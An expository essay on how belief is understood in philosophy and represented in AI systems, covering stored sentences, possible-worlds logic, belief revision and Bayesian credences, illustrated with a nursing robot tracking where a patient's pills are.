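# Representing belief in AI systems: the philosophical accounts, their computational forms, and what they assume about people

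## Belief, and three ways a computer can be said to represent it

In philosophy and cognitive science, belief is the attitude people have towards whatever they regard as true. Besides creeds and convictions, the word covers many ordinary beliefs, such as that one has a head or that Paris is in France. Most people hold these without reflecting on them and without the doubt that "I believe so" often signals in conversation. Everyday explanations of action also rely heavily on beliefs. In *Belief*, Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) give the example of Sydney, who walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and thinks there is one inside.

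People use the same vocabulary for machines, where it is easy to confuse several different things. For example, a nursing robot is in a patient's room. The patient's pills used to be in the bathroom cabinet, but while the patient slept, a nurse moved them to the bedside drawer, and the robot's camera recorded the move. The patient still thinks the pills are in the cabinet.

### Attitude, content and degree

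Philosophers usually classify belief as a propositional attitude, which is a stance towards a proposition. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, and it can be true or false. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" are two sentences that express the same proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the standard form for reporting an attitude as "S A that P", where S is the subject, A the attitude and P the proposition. For example, a nurse believes that the pills are in the drawer, and the patient's daughter, who has brought a toddler along, fears that they are. The content of a mental state is what it represents, so the nurse's belief and the daughter's fear are different attitudes with the same content. The patient also has a belief about where the pills are, but its content differs from that of the nurse's belief.

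Beliefs ought to match the world in a way that desires need not. If the drawer is empty, a nurse who believed the pills were there has made a mistake, but a nurse who only wanted them there has not. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. It matters for computers because an entry such as "pills: drawer" in the robot's memory has a content but doesn't specify the attitude. Depending on the rest of the program, it could record where the pills are or where the robot has orders to put them.

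Belief can be all or nothing, or it can come in degrees. In the all-or-nothing sense, a person can believe a proposition, disbelieve it (that is, believe its negation) or withhold judgement. Jackson, in *The Cognitive Science of Credence*, points out that these options leave out differences in confidence. Someone can believe both that the sun will rise tomorrow and that they will go to the gym later today, and still be much surer of the sunrise. A credence is a degree of belief, usually written as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), and Jackson puts the gym at around 0.8 and the sunrise at about 0.9999. Lotteries make it hard to equate full belief with high credence. Someone with one ticket in a large fair lottery may have a credence of 0.9999 that it will lose and yet, many people feel, not believe that it will, while believing with less confidence that their son is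 at school.

A belief is occurrent while a person has it in mind and standing the rest of the time. Harry, an example in the same encyclopedia entry on belief, thinks plaid ties are hideous, but the thought rarely crosses his mind, so his belief is usually a standing one. Tacit beliefs are ones a person has never stored. Anyone who believes that there are eight planets also seems to believe that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end, but nobody keeps all of those in memory. A common suggestion is that a person tacitly believes whatever follows quickly from what they explicitly believe. This leaves the boundary vague, since quickness is a matter of degree.

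The sleeping patient has a standing belief about the cabinet and, presumably, a tacit belief that the pills are not in the car park. The robot, however, can infer "the pills are not in the cabinet" from "pills: drawer" only if its program also contains some form of the rule that an object is in one place at a time, and applies it.

### What it takes to have a belief

Philosophers who accept all these distinctions still disagree about what makes it true that someone believes something.

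Representationalists hold that believing the pills are in the drawer means having a mental representation with that content, ready for use in reasoning and action. Jerry Fodor, one of the most prominent representationalists, thought these representations were sentences in an inner "language of thought"; others think they are more like maps.

Functionalists hold that a state is a belief because of its functional role, meaning its typical causes and effects. Seeing the nurse fill the drawer tends to cause the belief that the pills are there, and that belief, together with a wish for the pills, tends to cause an intention to open the drawer. What the state is made of matters only secondarily, just as a hard drive is still a hard drive whether it uses magnetic tape or lasers.

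Dispositionalists identify the belief with a pattern of tendencies to go to the drawer, answer "in the drawer", and show surprise if it is empty. Earlier dispositionalists focused mainly on outward behaviour. Later ones, including Eric Schwitzgebel, also count tendencies to think and feel, so a person who keeps quiet about an opinion can still have it.

Interpretationists, chiefly Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, explain belief from the standpoint of someone trying to make sense of the believer. For Dennett, the nurse believes that the pills are in the drawer if treating her as rational, with that belief and suitable desires, captures a pattern in her behaviour that a description of her physics or mechanical design would miss.

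Eliminativists such as Paul Churchland deny that beliefs exist. They regard everyday psychology as a false theory, and they expect a mature science of the brain to drop "belief" as chemistry dropped phlogiston, the substance that early chemists thought burning materials gave off.

The first four positions overlap considerably. Fodor was both a functionalist and a representationalist, and one can read dispositionalism as a functionalism based only on a belief's effects, not its causes. Mandelbaum and Ballarini group the dispositional and interpretational views under Schwitzgebel's label "superficialism", because both allow creatures with quite different internal workings to share a belief. They also note that in most of the older literature, thermostats and chess computers counted as believers only on a strongly dispositional view or in some derivative sense. They think language models complicate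 this, because systems with complex enough internal representations might qualify under more of the theories.

### Where the Bayesian view fits

Bayesians work with credences, and their theory is mostly about how credences should relate to one another and how they should change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives two core norms. Probabilism requires that a person's credences in a set of possibilities, exactly one of which must hold, are never negative and sum to 1. The person's credence in any proposition must then equal the sum of their credences in the possibilities where it is true. Conditionalization requires a person who learns new evidence to reduce their credence in every possibility it rules out to zero, and to scale up the rest by a common factor until they again sum to 1.

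Suppose the daughter, who has heard conflicting stories, starts with credences of 0.6 for the cabinet, 0.3 for the drawer and 0.1 for the kitchen. She opens the cabinet and finds no pills. Her credence for the cabinet falls to zero, and dividing the other two by their sum, 0.4, gives 0.75 for the drawer and 0.25 for the kitchen. The drawer is still three times as likely as the kitchen, as it should be, because an empty cabinet favours neither.

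This arithmetic doesn't settle what it is for her to have a credence of 0.75. A representationalist could take it to be a stored quantity. A dispositionalist could point to her readiness to try the drawer first, or to pay up to 75 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the pills are there. An interpretationist could take it to be the number that makes the best sense of her choices. The norms constrain the numbers in the same way whichever of these is right, so the Bayesian view is compatible with several of the other accounts.

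One exception is the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who held that credences are by nature betting behaviour. Early writers tended to assume that credences obey the probability axioms by definition, but Jackson reports that many epistemologists now allow that real people's credences can be vague or incoherent. The formal models in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* also describe an ideally rational agent. According to Jackson, philosophers have applied dispositionalism and perhaps interpretationism to credence, but have largely not tried applying the other theories of belief.

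### Three senses of "representing belief"

The phrase can mean that the robot has a state that functions as *its own belief*. The camera's record of the move produced the state, the planning software consults it, and when a nurse asks for the pills, the arm goes to the drawer. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) sets out two conditions that theories of representation have converged on: a state must reliably carry information about the thing it represents, and the system must use that information in what it does next. A line in a log file that the program never reads meets only the first condition. The state must also be capable of error. If the nurse moves the pills again, out of the camera's range, the robot's state should count as false. Whether a state that meets all three conditions is a belief or only a representation depends on one's account of belief.

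The phrase can also mean that the robot has *a model of what somebody else believes*. Here the robot records that the patient thinks the pills are in the cabinet, and that record is true even though the patient's belief is false. Researchers on household robots build and test systems of this kind. *MindPower* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 590 simulated home scenes in which an AI model has to work out its own beliefs about the scene and those of the person in it, then decide how to help. In *MindHelper* (2026), a man is mistaken about where an apple is, and a simulated robot does not intervene until the mistake stops him from finding it. The robot then fetches the apple from the refrigerator. To do this, it has to store the apple's actual location and the location the man believes separately, and detect that they differ.

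The terminology for orders of belief is not settled. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) uses "first-order false beliefs" for understanding that another person is wrong about a plain fact. Zhang and colleagues call the robot's estimate of a person's belief "second-order", because they count the robot's own view of the room as first-order.

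Finally, "representing belief" can refer to *a description that observers apply*. A visitor who knows nothing of the robot's software watches it roll past the cabinet to the drawer and says that it thinks the pills are in there. This description is useful if it helps the visitor predict what the robot will do next. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether an observer can infer a single hidden number from a language model's outputs, read that number as a degree of belief, and use it to predict how the model will respond to new prompts. The description worked well for highly capable models, and in general it worked better the more capable the model was. Such a result supports talking of the model's beliefs, but it does not locate anything inside the model.

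A computer can represent belief in one of these ways without doing so in the others. If an engineer in the next room is secretly steering the robot by remote control, the visitor's description predicts its movements as well as before, but the belief that guides them is the engineer's. A hospital database with the entry "patient thinks pills are in cabinet" represents the patient's belief, but hardly anyone would say the database itself believes anything. Confusing the three also leads to errors. A technician who finds "cabinet" in the robot's memory, and takes the robot's model of the patient for the robot's own belief, will wrongly conclude that the robot is mistaken. The same error is easy to make with language models, because they process text full of other people's opinions.

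An interpretationist will object to separating the robot's own belief too sharply from the observer's description. On that view, having the belief consists only in being described well enough by it across a wide enough range of behaviour.

### How a language model works

Much of the current dispute about machine belief concerns language models. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that takes a stretch of text, called the context, and returns a probability for each possible next word. Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English they are mostly whole words.

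Suppose the context is "The nurse put the pills in the". Software splits it into tokens and replaces each token with a vector, a list of perhaps 768 or 1,024 numbers. The vectors then pass through the many layers of a neural network, where small computing units multiply the numbers they receive by weights and pass on the results. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same from one context to the next. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is named for its 405 billion weights. Activations are the numbers the network computes as it processes a context, so they differ with every context. In the transformer, the design behind most current models, each token's vector also takes in information from other tokens, so the vector for "it" can reflect what "it" refers to.

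The last layer produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary, perhaps 0.5 for "drawer", 0.3 for "cabinet" and almost 0 for "soup". These are probabilities of words, and they may or may not be related to credences. The program then samples, which means that it picks a token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how likely it is to pick the less probable tokens. The program adds the chosen token to the context and runs the network again, repeating this until the model produces a special token that ends the response.

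Training sets the network's weights. In pretraining, developers run the network over text, often trillions of tokens of it, and after each prediction adjust the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. A network that gets good at this picks up many facts, because having the name Virginia Woolf available, for example, helps it predict the words after "The author of *A Room of One's Own* is". But the pretrained network only continues text. When a user asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced another request of the same sort.

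Developers therefore train the model further as an assistant, first on instructions paired with good responses, then on pairs of responses where people or other models preferred one, and then on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, where correct solutions earn a reward. Millière and Buckner warn against concluding from the pretraining task that such a system only predicts tokens. That conclusion leaves out the later training, and the goal a system was trained on doesn't fully describe what the system does.

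Information can enter a language model through training or through a prompt. Training on text that says Paris is in France changes the weights, so the information is available in every conversation. If a user types that the pills are in the drawer, that information is present only in the context and the activations. Jurafsky and Martin stress that a prompt does not change the weights, and that whatever the model picked up from it is lost when the conversation ends. This distinction corresponds only loosely to the one between standing and occurrent belief, because a sentence can stay in the context for an hour without affecting the model's output.

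A robot may also store information outside its neural network. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent of this type as a language model plus a harness, the ordinary code that assembles the prompts, calls other programs and keeps track of the state of the task. If the nursing robot works like this, its record of the pills may be a line in a file that the harness copies into each new prompt. Anyone who wants to know what the robot believes then has to decide whether the candidate believer is the network alone or the network together with its file.

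## Belief as a stored sentence or a set of possible worlds

The line "pills: drawer" in the nursing robot's file is close to what Jerry Fodor took a belief to be, a sentence in the language of thought. In his view, this language is an inborn code with its own vocabulary and grammar, which all humans share whatever language they speak. When a nurse believes that the pills are in the drawer, philosophers say that she has a sentence of that code in her "belief box", which is shorthand for how she uses the sentence. If she only wanted the pills to be in the drawer, she might have the same sentence in a "desire box", and it would lead her to put them there.

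According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief, Fodor's argument that beliefs involve stored sentences starts from the productivity and systematicity of thought. Thought is productive because there is no obvious limit to the number of new things a person can think. It is systematic because someone who can think that the nurse is looking for the patient can normally also think that the patient is looking for the nurse. Both facts are much easier to explain if thoughts have parts that combine in new ways than if each belief is a separate state with no parts. But they are better evidence that thoughts have parts than that thoughts are sentences. Maps also have parts, and anyone who can draw a river north of a mountain can draw the mountain north of the river.

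### Knowledge bases, and beliefs that nobody stored

The computational version of the belief box is a knowledge base, a collection of sentences in a formal language. It comes with an inference engine, a program that derives further sentences from the ones in the collection. Suppose the robot's knowledge base has these entries:

- in(pills, drawer)
- separate(drawer, cabinet)
- if in(x, y) and separate(y, z), then not in(x, z)

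A nurse asks the robot to confirm that the pills are not in the cabinet. The engine looks for the sentence "not in(pills, cabinet)" and doesn't find it. It then looks for a rule with a conclusion of that form, and finds one that matches when x is the pills and z is the cabinet. The rule requires some y that contains the pills and is separate from the cabinet. The drawer meets both conditions, so the robot answers yes. Programmers call this backward chaining, because the engine works back from the question. An engine can also chain forwards, deriving whatever it can as each fact arrives and storing the results. This makes answers quicker but fills the memory with sentences nobody may ever ask about.

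Either way, somebody has to supply the facts and rules, and people seem to have beliefs about almost everything. A stock example is that zebras do not wear overcoats. Most people agree as soon as they hear it, though they have never thought about it before. An engineer could store that sentence, but would then need others about zebras and raincoats, giraffes and overcoats, and so on.

Representationalists usually count such beliefs as tacit because they follow quickly from stored ones. The robot could derive the sentence about zebras from "zebras are wild animals", "wild animals do not wear clothes" and "overcoats are clothes". But how quickly a computer derives a sentence depends on its processor, the order in which the inference engine tries its rules, and how many irrelevant entries it has to search. The robot would then lose some of its beliefs if the same knowledge base were moved to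 a slower machine, which seems wrong.

Many databases use the closed-world assumption, which treats any sentence the program can't derive as false. This handles the zebra example, and it works for a railway timetable, where a train that isn't listed doesn't run. But if someone asks a robot that works this way whether the patient is allergic to penicillin, it will answer no even if nobody has checked, because it treats having no belief about the allergy as believing that there isn't one.

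Patterns of behaviour can also look like beliefs without following from anything in the store. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a chess program that nearly always brings its queen out early, although its code contains no instruction to do so and nothing that quickly implies one. The pattern results from many specific strategies acting together. A representationalist who counts it as a belief has moved much closer to dispositionalism.

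Maps store beliefs more efficiently than lists of sentences do. One diagram of the solar system shows that there are fewer than nine planets, fewer than ten, and so on. Moving a mountain on a map also changes its distance from every town at once, whereas a list of sentences would need a separate inference for each town. But someone can write "there are some lakes east of the mountain" without deciding how many lakes there are or exactly where they go, while someone drawing a map has to decide both. It is also unclear how one map could hold two contradictory beliefs.

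### Belief as what a person has not ruled out

In his 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*, the logician Jaakko Hintikka represented belief using possible worlds, the complete ways things could be, rather than stored sentences. He divided these worlds into those that fit what a person believes and those that don't. The person believes p if p is true in every world that fits.

If only two questions matter for a nurse on the evening shift, whether the pills are in the drawer and whether the drawer is locked, then there are four possible worlds, one for each combination of answers.

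| World | Pills in the drawer? | Drawer locked? | Fits the nurse's beliefs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | yes | yes | yes |
| w2 | yes | no | yes |
| w3 (actual) | no | yes | no |
| w4 | no | no | no |

The nurse thinks the pills are in the drawer and has no opinion about whether the drawer is locked. In fact, a colleague has taken the pills and locked the drawer, so the actual world is w3.

Logicians describe which worlds fit by means of an accessibility relation, R. World v is accessible from world w, or wRv for short, if v is compatible with everything the person believes in w. In this model w1 and w2 are accessible from all four worlds, and w3 and w4 are accessible from none. If Bp means that the nurse believes p, the rule is:

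Bp is true at w if and only if p is true at every v such that wRv.

At w3, the nurse believes whatever is true in both w1 and w2. The pills are in the drawer in both, so she believes that they are. The drawer is locked in w1 and unlocked in w2, so she believes neither that it is locked nor that it isn't. Her belief about the pills is false, which is possible because the actual world, w3, is not accessible from itself. The model also covers her beliefs about her own beliefs. The worlds accessible from w1 and from w2 are again w1 and w2, so at both she believes that the pills are in the drawer. At w3, she therefore believes that she believes it.

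The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) reports that many logicians use a system called KD45 to represent belief. The system is named after its axioms, K, D, 4 and 5, and each except K corresponds to a condition on the accessibility relation.

| Axiom | In symbols | In words | Condition on accessibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | B(p → q) → (Bp → Bq) | Someone who believes p, and believes that p implies q, believes q. | None |
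| D | ¬B(p ∧ ¬p) | Nobody believes a contradiction. | From every world, at least one world is accessible. |
| 4 | Bp → BBp | Someone who believes p believes that they believe it. | If wRv and vRu, then wRu. |
| 5 | ¬Bp → B¬Bp | Someone who does not believe p believes that they do not believe it. | If wRv and wRu, then vRu. |

A logic of knowledge would add the axiom that whatever someone knows is true, which requires every world to be accessible from itself. Axiom 5 is the most controversial of the four, since it implies that whenever people don't believe something, they believe that they don't believe it. A patient who has never heard of warfarin presumably doesn't believe that it thins the blood, but it is odd to say that he believes he lacks this belief.

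For a single agent, the possible-worlds account needs only a simple data structure. In *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, Halpern and Pucella define a KD45 model as a set of worlds, a truth value for each basic proposition at each world, and a non-empty subset of worlds that the agent considers possible. A program can test whether the agent believes p by checking that p is true at every world in that subset. The number of worlds doubles with each yes-or-no question, so thirty questions give more than a billion worlds, and practical programs need a more compact description of the set.

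### Logical omniscience

Possible worlds solve the problem of tacit belief too well. Suppose that the nurse believes p, and that q follows logically from p.

1. Since she believes p, it is true at every world accessible to her.
2. Since q follows from p, there is no possible world where p is true and q is false.
3. So q is true at every world accessible to her.
4. So she believes q.

The argument works for any number of premises, because all of them are true at every accessible world. It also works with no premises, so she believes every logical truth, however complicated. Logicians call this result logical omniscience. Dropping axioms D, 4 and 5 does not avoid it, because the argument uses only the definition of belief.

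In *Belief and Incompleteness*, two computer agents are about to play chess. Both know the rules, which determine whether White can force a win, so they conclude that they must both know whether White can and that there is no reason to play. In fact, neither can work out the answer, because there are far too many possible games. The assumption that agents know everything that follows from what they know causes a more serious problem in computer security. Some forms of encryption depend on the fact that an eavesdropper who sees a very large number usually can't find its prime factors. But the factors follow from the number by arithmetic, so a logically omniscient eavesdropper would already know them.

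Hintikka acknowledged from the start that a person who knows p may fail to see that q follows, and suggested that denying q would then be "indefensible" for that person, though not irrational. His critics objected that this finds fault with the person's beliefs when the real trouble is a lack of brainpower. The philosopher Isaac Levi later proposed that the logic describes what people are committed to believing, rather than what they actually believe. That is reasonable, but predicting what the nurse will do next requires knowing her actual beliefs.

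### Repairs and what they cost

Levesque (1984), in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, distinguished two kinds of belief. A person's implicit beliefs include everything that logically follows from them, as in Hintikka's logic. Explicit belief uses situations instead of worlds, and a situation can make a sentence true, false, both or neither. Suppose the nurse explicitly believes p and also "not-p or q", which is equivalent to "p implies q". In a situation where p is both true and false, both of her beliefs are true even if q isn't, so she need not explicitly believe q. Explicit belief avoids logical omniscience only in part, because anyone who explicitly believes that the pills are in the drawer still explicitly believes every "or" sentence that begins with that claim, such as "the pills are in the drawer or Napoleon was left-handed".

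In *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern introduced awareness logic, which adds a list of the sentences an agent is aware of. The agent explicitly believes p if p is true at every accessible world and is on the list. This works well for the patient who has never heard of warfarin, because the modeller can leave out every sentence that mentions it. But the chess players are aware of everything in the question, including White and winning. To represent them as not knowing the answer, the modeller has to leave the sentence that states it off the list, and nothing in the logic justifies this.

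Kurt Konolige returned to stored sentences in *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics* (1984). In his model, an agent has an initial set of beliefs and a set of inference rules, which may be too weak to derive everything that follows. This closely resembles a knowledge base with an inference engine, so it suits robots. It also explains each gap in the agent's beliefs, since the agent fails to believe a consequence q when its rules can't derive it. The difficulty is finding the right rules. If the modeller lets the nurse infer q from p and "p implies q" any number of times, a thousand-step argument becomes as easy for her as a two-step one.

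Kaplan and Schubert (2000) instead treat reasoning as a finite computation on what the agent has learned, without specifying the computation. If the computation meets certain conditions, one agent can soundly infer another's beliefs by simulating the other's reasoning with its own.

Another way to avoid omniscience is to let agents consider impossible worlds, where contradictions they haven't noticed can be true. But this allows so much freedom that it is hard to say what the worlds still explain. Halpern and Pucella review a proof that, for any finite list of sentences, a modeller can build an awareness model or an impossible-worlds model in which the agent knows exactly those sentences, even if the list includes "p and q" but not p. The proof depends on allowing the agent to consider no genuinely possible worlds. If the agent must consider at least one, some constraints return, and it can't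 explicitly believe both p and not-p. In *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience* (2006), Jago makes a related argument about a proposal by the logician Max Cresswell. Amending the proposal to avoid its unpalatable consequences, Jago argues, turns it into a theory of stored sentences, the kind of theory that defenders of possible worlds often criticize.

Lorini (2018), in *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases*, starts with stored sentences and derives the possible worlds from them. Each agent has a belief base, the set of sentences it explicitly believes, and the worlds accessible to it are those where all of these sentences are true. The agent implicitly believes whatever is true in all those worlds. This is probably the most natural way to combine the two views in a robot, because the worlds follow from the sentences it stores and nobody has to specify them by hand. Most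 human tacit beliefs, though, seem to lie somewhere between what a person has stored and everything that follows from it.

The way people store beliefs may also explain some failures of inference. In the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Mandelbaum and Ballarini contrast a single web of belief with fragmented storage, where updating one belief need not affect related beliefs elsewhere. Someone could store p in one fragment and "p implies q" in another, and never combine them to infer q. In *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, Fagin and Halpern proposed a logic based on a similar idea, which models each agent as a "society of minds" whose clusters of belief can contradict one another.

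### Clark Kent and Superman

Even without long chains of reasoning, the possible-worlds model fails to distinguish some beliefs that people hold separately. Lois Lane doesn't know that Clark Kent is Superman, so she believes that Clark Kent is in the room but does not believe that Superman is. If the two names refer to the same man in every possible world, as most philosophers since Saul Kripke have thought, then the worlds where Clark Kent is in the room are exactly the worlds where Superman is, so the model has to give Lois both beliefs or neither. If she also believes that Superman is *not* in the room, no possible world fits what she believes, and axiom D fails. This is a version of Frege's puzzle, named after the logician Gottlob Frege, who asked how it can be informative to learn that the morning star is the evening star.

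Mathematics raises the same problem. "1 + 1 = 2" and "the cosine of 0 is 1" are true in every world, so believing one should amount to believing the other. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker replied that such beliefs are partly about sentences. A child can believe that "1 + 1 = 2" expresses a truth without believing the same of the sentence about cosines. Similarly, Lois might not rule out worlds where the name "Superman" belongs to someone else. Few philosophers have accepted this reply for mathematics, and it brings sentences back into a theory that was meant to do without them.

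A knowledge base can represent Lois's beliefs by containing in(clark, room) without in(superman, room), as long as nothing in it implies that Clark and Superman are the same person. The same thing happens by accident when a hospital has two records for one patient under different spellings of his name.

But treating beliefs as stored sentences creates too many distinctions. "The pills are in the drawer" and "the drawer contains the pills" are different sentences, and so are "p and q" and "q and p", yet the beliefs they express hardly seem to differ. Fodor's shared code removes the difference between an English sentence and its German translation, but we still can't tell which of the two sentences about the drawer a nurse has in her head, or whether a colleague who has the other one agrees with her. A programmer can convert sentences to a standard form before comparing them, but has to decide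 which differences to ignore. Ignoring every difference between logically equivalent sentences brings back the problem with "1 + 1 = 2".

### Changing beliefs

The standard theory of how a set of beliefs should change is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains its three operations on a set of beliefs S. Expansion, S + p, adds p and everything that then follows. Contraction, S ÷ p, removes p and enough other beliefs that p no longer follows from the rest. Revision, S * p, adds p and removes enough other beliefs to keep the set consistent. Revision combines the other two operations by first removing the negation of p and then adding p, so S * p = (S ÷ ¬p) + p.

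Suppose the robot believes that the pills are in the drawer (d). Because of a hospital rule, it also believes that if the pills are in the drawer, the drawer is locked (d → l). It follows that the drawer is locked (l). Then the camera shows that it is unlocked (¬l).

To revise by ¬l, the robot first contracts by l. It finds the largest subsets of its beliefs that do not imply l, which are {d} and {d → l}. It can keep one of them, or only what they have in common, which here is nothing. Then it adds ¬l. If it kept the rule d → l, it infers that the pills are not in the drawer and will search elsewhere. If it kept d, it believes that the pills are in an unlocked drawer. If it kept neither, it has no view about where they are.

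Logic allows all of these results. Gärdenfors proposed that people should choose by entrenchment, giving up the beliefs that are least useful in inquiry and deliberation. In general, that means keeping laws of nature and giving up single facts, since laws explain more. But a hospital rule is less reliable than a law of nature, because nurses do forget to lock drawers, so the robot should probably keep d.

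The four worlds from the earlier table show the same revision. At first the robot considers only w1 possible, where the pills are in the locked drawer. The camera then shows that the drawer is unlocked, which rules out w1 and leaves w2, where the pills are in the drawer, and w4, where they are elsewhere. The robot now considers possible whichever of these is closer to what it believed before, or both if they are equally close. Adam Grove proved in 1988 that choosing the closest worlds matches AGM revision with an orderly ranking of what to keep, but whoever builds the robot still has to supply that ranking.

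The example used a short list, but AGM's sets are logically closed, meaning they contain everything that follows from them. *Formalizing a Deductively Open Belief Space* points out that such a set is hard or impossible to produce in a working system. Closure also leads to AGM's most disputed principle, the recovery postulate, which requires that giving up p and then adding it back restores every original belief.

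Recovery can restore a belief that has lost its only evidence, even though it seems harmless in simple cases, such as when someone stops believing that she has a dollar in her pocket and then finds it. Suppose someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and gives up even the belief that Cleopatra had a child. Later a reliable source reports that she did have a child. By recovery, the reader must again believe that she had a son and a daughter, although the only evidence for that was the novel.

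This happens because of closure. Anyone who believes that Cleopatra had a son also believes the logical consequences of that belief, including that if she had a child, she had a son. This conditional doesn't help to show that she had a child, so AGM contraction keeps it. When the belief that she had a child is restored, it and the conditional together imply that she had a son, so that belief returns too.

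A belief base avoids the problem. If the reader's base contains just "she had a son" and "she had a daughter", giving up "she had a child" removes both, and the conditional is lost too because nothing else supported it. Adding "she had a child" then adds only that. Attempts to avoid recovery while keeping closed sets have been less successful. One of them, severe withdrawal, ties unrelated beliefs together. If a scholar believes that her car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, there is at least one of these beliefs she cannot give up without losing the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, revised in July 2026, finding a plausible contraction for closed sets without recovery is still an open problem.

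Belief bases also record which beliefs a person holds independently and which they merely derive, a distinction that closed sets and sets of worlds leave out. In the encyclopedia's example, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently. Bob derives the second from the first and his belief that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. Their beliefs have the same logical consequences, so both sets of beliefs are compatible with the same possible worlds. When the two men learn that the party will oppose the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to.

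Standard AGM revision always accepts new information, so a robot using it would believe a confused patient who said the pills were on the roof, while a sensible nurse would not. Logicians have developed versions that can reject new information. In semi-revision, a new sentence is accepted only if it has more epistemic value than the old beliefs it contradicts. To apply this, the robot needs a measure of each sentence's epistemic value, which a plain list of sentences doesn't include.

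## Belief as a degree of probability

A robot can record how far to trust each sentence by storing a credence for it, provided that someone can explain what the number means. In the 1920s and 1930s, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti independently explained credences in terms of bets.

### Bets and sure losses

As Jackson states the betting definition, a person's credence in a proposition is n if she would buy or sell, for n units of value, a bet that pays one unit if the proposition is true and nothing if it is false. The units measure value rather than money because an extra dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one.

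Ramsey thought that people bet all the time, since anyone who walks to the station is betting that a train will run. He thought that bets measure how far a person is prepared to act on a belief, and that this is distinct from the bets themselves. De Finetti thought that a degree of belief consists only in the bets a person would accept.

Betting prices also give a reason for credences to obey the probability axioms. Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and a credence of 0.6 that it won't. She will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. She has spent $1.20 and exactly one ticket will pay, so she loses 20 cents whether or not it rains. If both credences were 0.4, a bookmaker could buy the two tickets from her for 80 cents and collect $1, and she would again lose 20 cents. She avoids a sure loss on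 these bets only if her two credences sum to 1.

Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. Credences expose a person to one if and only if they break the axioms. She could refuse to bet, or buy the first ticket and then decline the second, so many philosophers read the argument as being about consistency rather than money. Her credences are inconsistent because they imply a total price of $1.20 for two tickets that are together worth exactly $1.

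### Learning from evidence

In symbols, conditionalization requires someone with credences P who learns E, and nothing more, to replace her credence in a hypothesis H with her old credence in H given E:

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E)

Bayes' theorem rewrites this in terms that are often easier to estimate:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Take the confused patient who says that the pills are on the roof, whom a robot using standard AGM revision would have to believe. Let H be that they are on the roof, with a prior credence of 0.0001, and let E be that the patient says so. If the patient would say it with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.01 if it were false, then:

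1. P(E | H) × P(H) = 0.9 × 0.0001 = 0.00009.
2. P(E | not-H) × P(not-H) = 0.01 × 0.9999 = 0.009999.
3. P(E) is the sum of these, 0.010089.
4. P(H | E) = 0.00009 / 0.010089, or about 0.009.

The robot's credence rises almost ninetyfold but stays below 1%. The robot has learned for certain only that the patient said something. If it half heard the remark and is 70% sure that the word was "roof", it can use a rule from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, which averages the credence it would have if the word was "roof" and the credence it would have if it wasn't, weighted 0.7 and 0.3. The result is about 0.006.

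A bookmaker can also make a Dutch book against someone who plans to violate conditionalization. The patient's daughter had credences of 0.6 for the cabinet, 0.3 for the drawer and 0.1 for the kitchen, so conditionalization requires her to move to 0.75 for the drawer if she finds the cabinet empty. Suppose she plans to move only to 0.6. A bookmaker who knows this sells her two tickets at prices that are fair by her present credences. The first costs 75 cents and pays $1 if the pills are in the drawer, with a refund if they are in the cabinet. The second costs 4 cents and pays 10 cents if the cabinet is empty. If the pills are in the cabinet, she gets her 75 cents back but loses the 4 cents. If the cabinet is empty, she gains 6 cents on the second ticket, but she now values the first at 60 cents and sells it back to him at that price, losing 15 cents on it and 9 cents overall.

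Some practical evidence also supports the rule. *Coherence, charity and triangulation in statistical modelling* (Sumpter, 2026) cites the Good Judgment Project, a tournament in which thousands of volunteers forecast world events. The most accurate forecasters made many small changes to finely graded probabilities, while others made occasional large ones.

### Objections to defining credence by bets

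The philosophers Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek described a Zen monk who gazes at a mountain, confident that it is Everest and not K2. He is indifferent among all things, so no price for a bet appeals to him more than any other. If he has credences, they can't consist in his betting behaviour.

Making a bet can also change the probability of the outcome being bet on, as *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief* discusses. For example, a man may be 95% sure that he will make no bets today, but he would be foolish to pay 95 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if he makes none, because buying the ticket is a bet.

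A more general approach starts from all of a person's preferences. Mathematicians and philosophers have proved "representation theorems", which show that one can derive credences from preferences that satisfy certain conditions. One condition is transitivity, which means that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. People often violate these conditions. Their preferences may also reflect something besides credence and value. Jackson repeats an example of people who know that cockroaches are harmless but would still leave the room rather than brush one off a desk.

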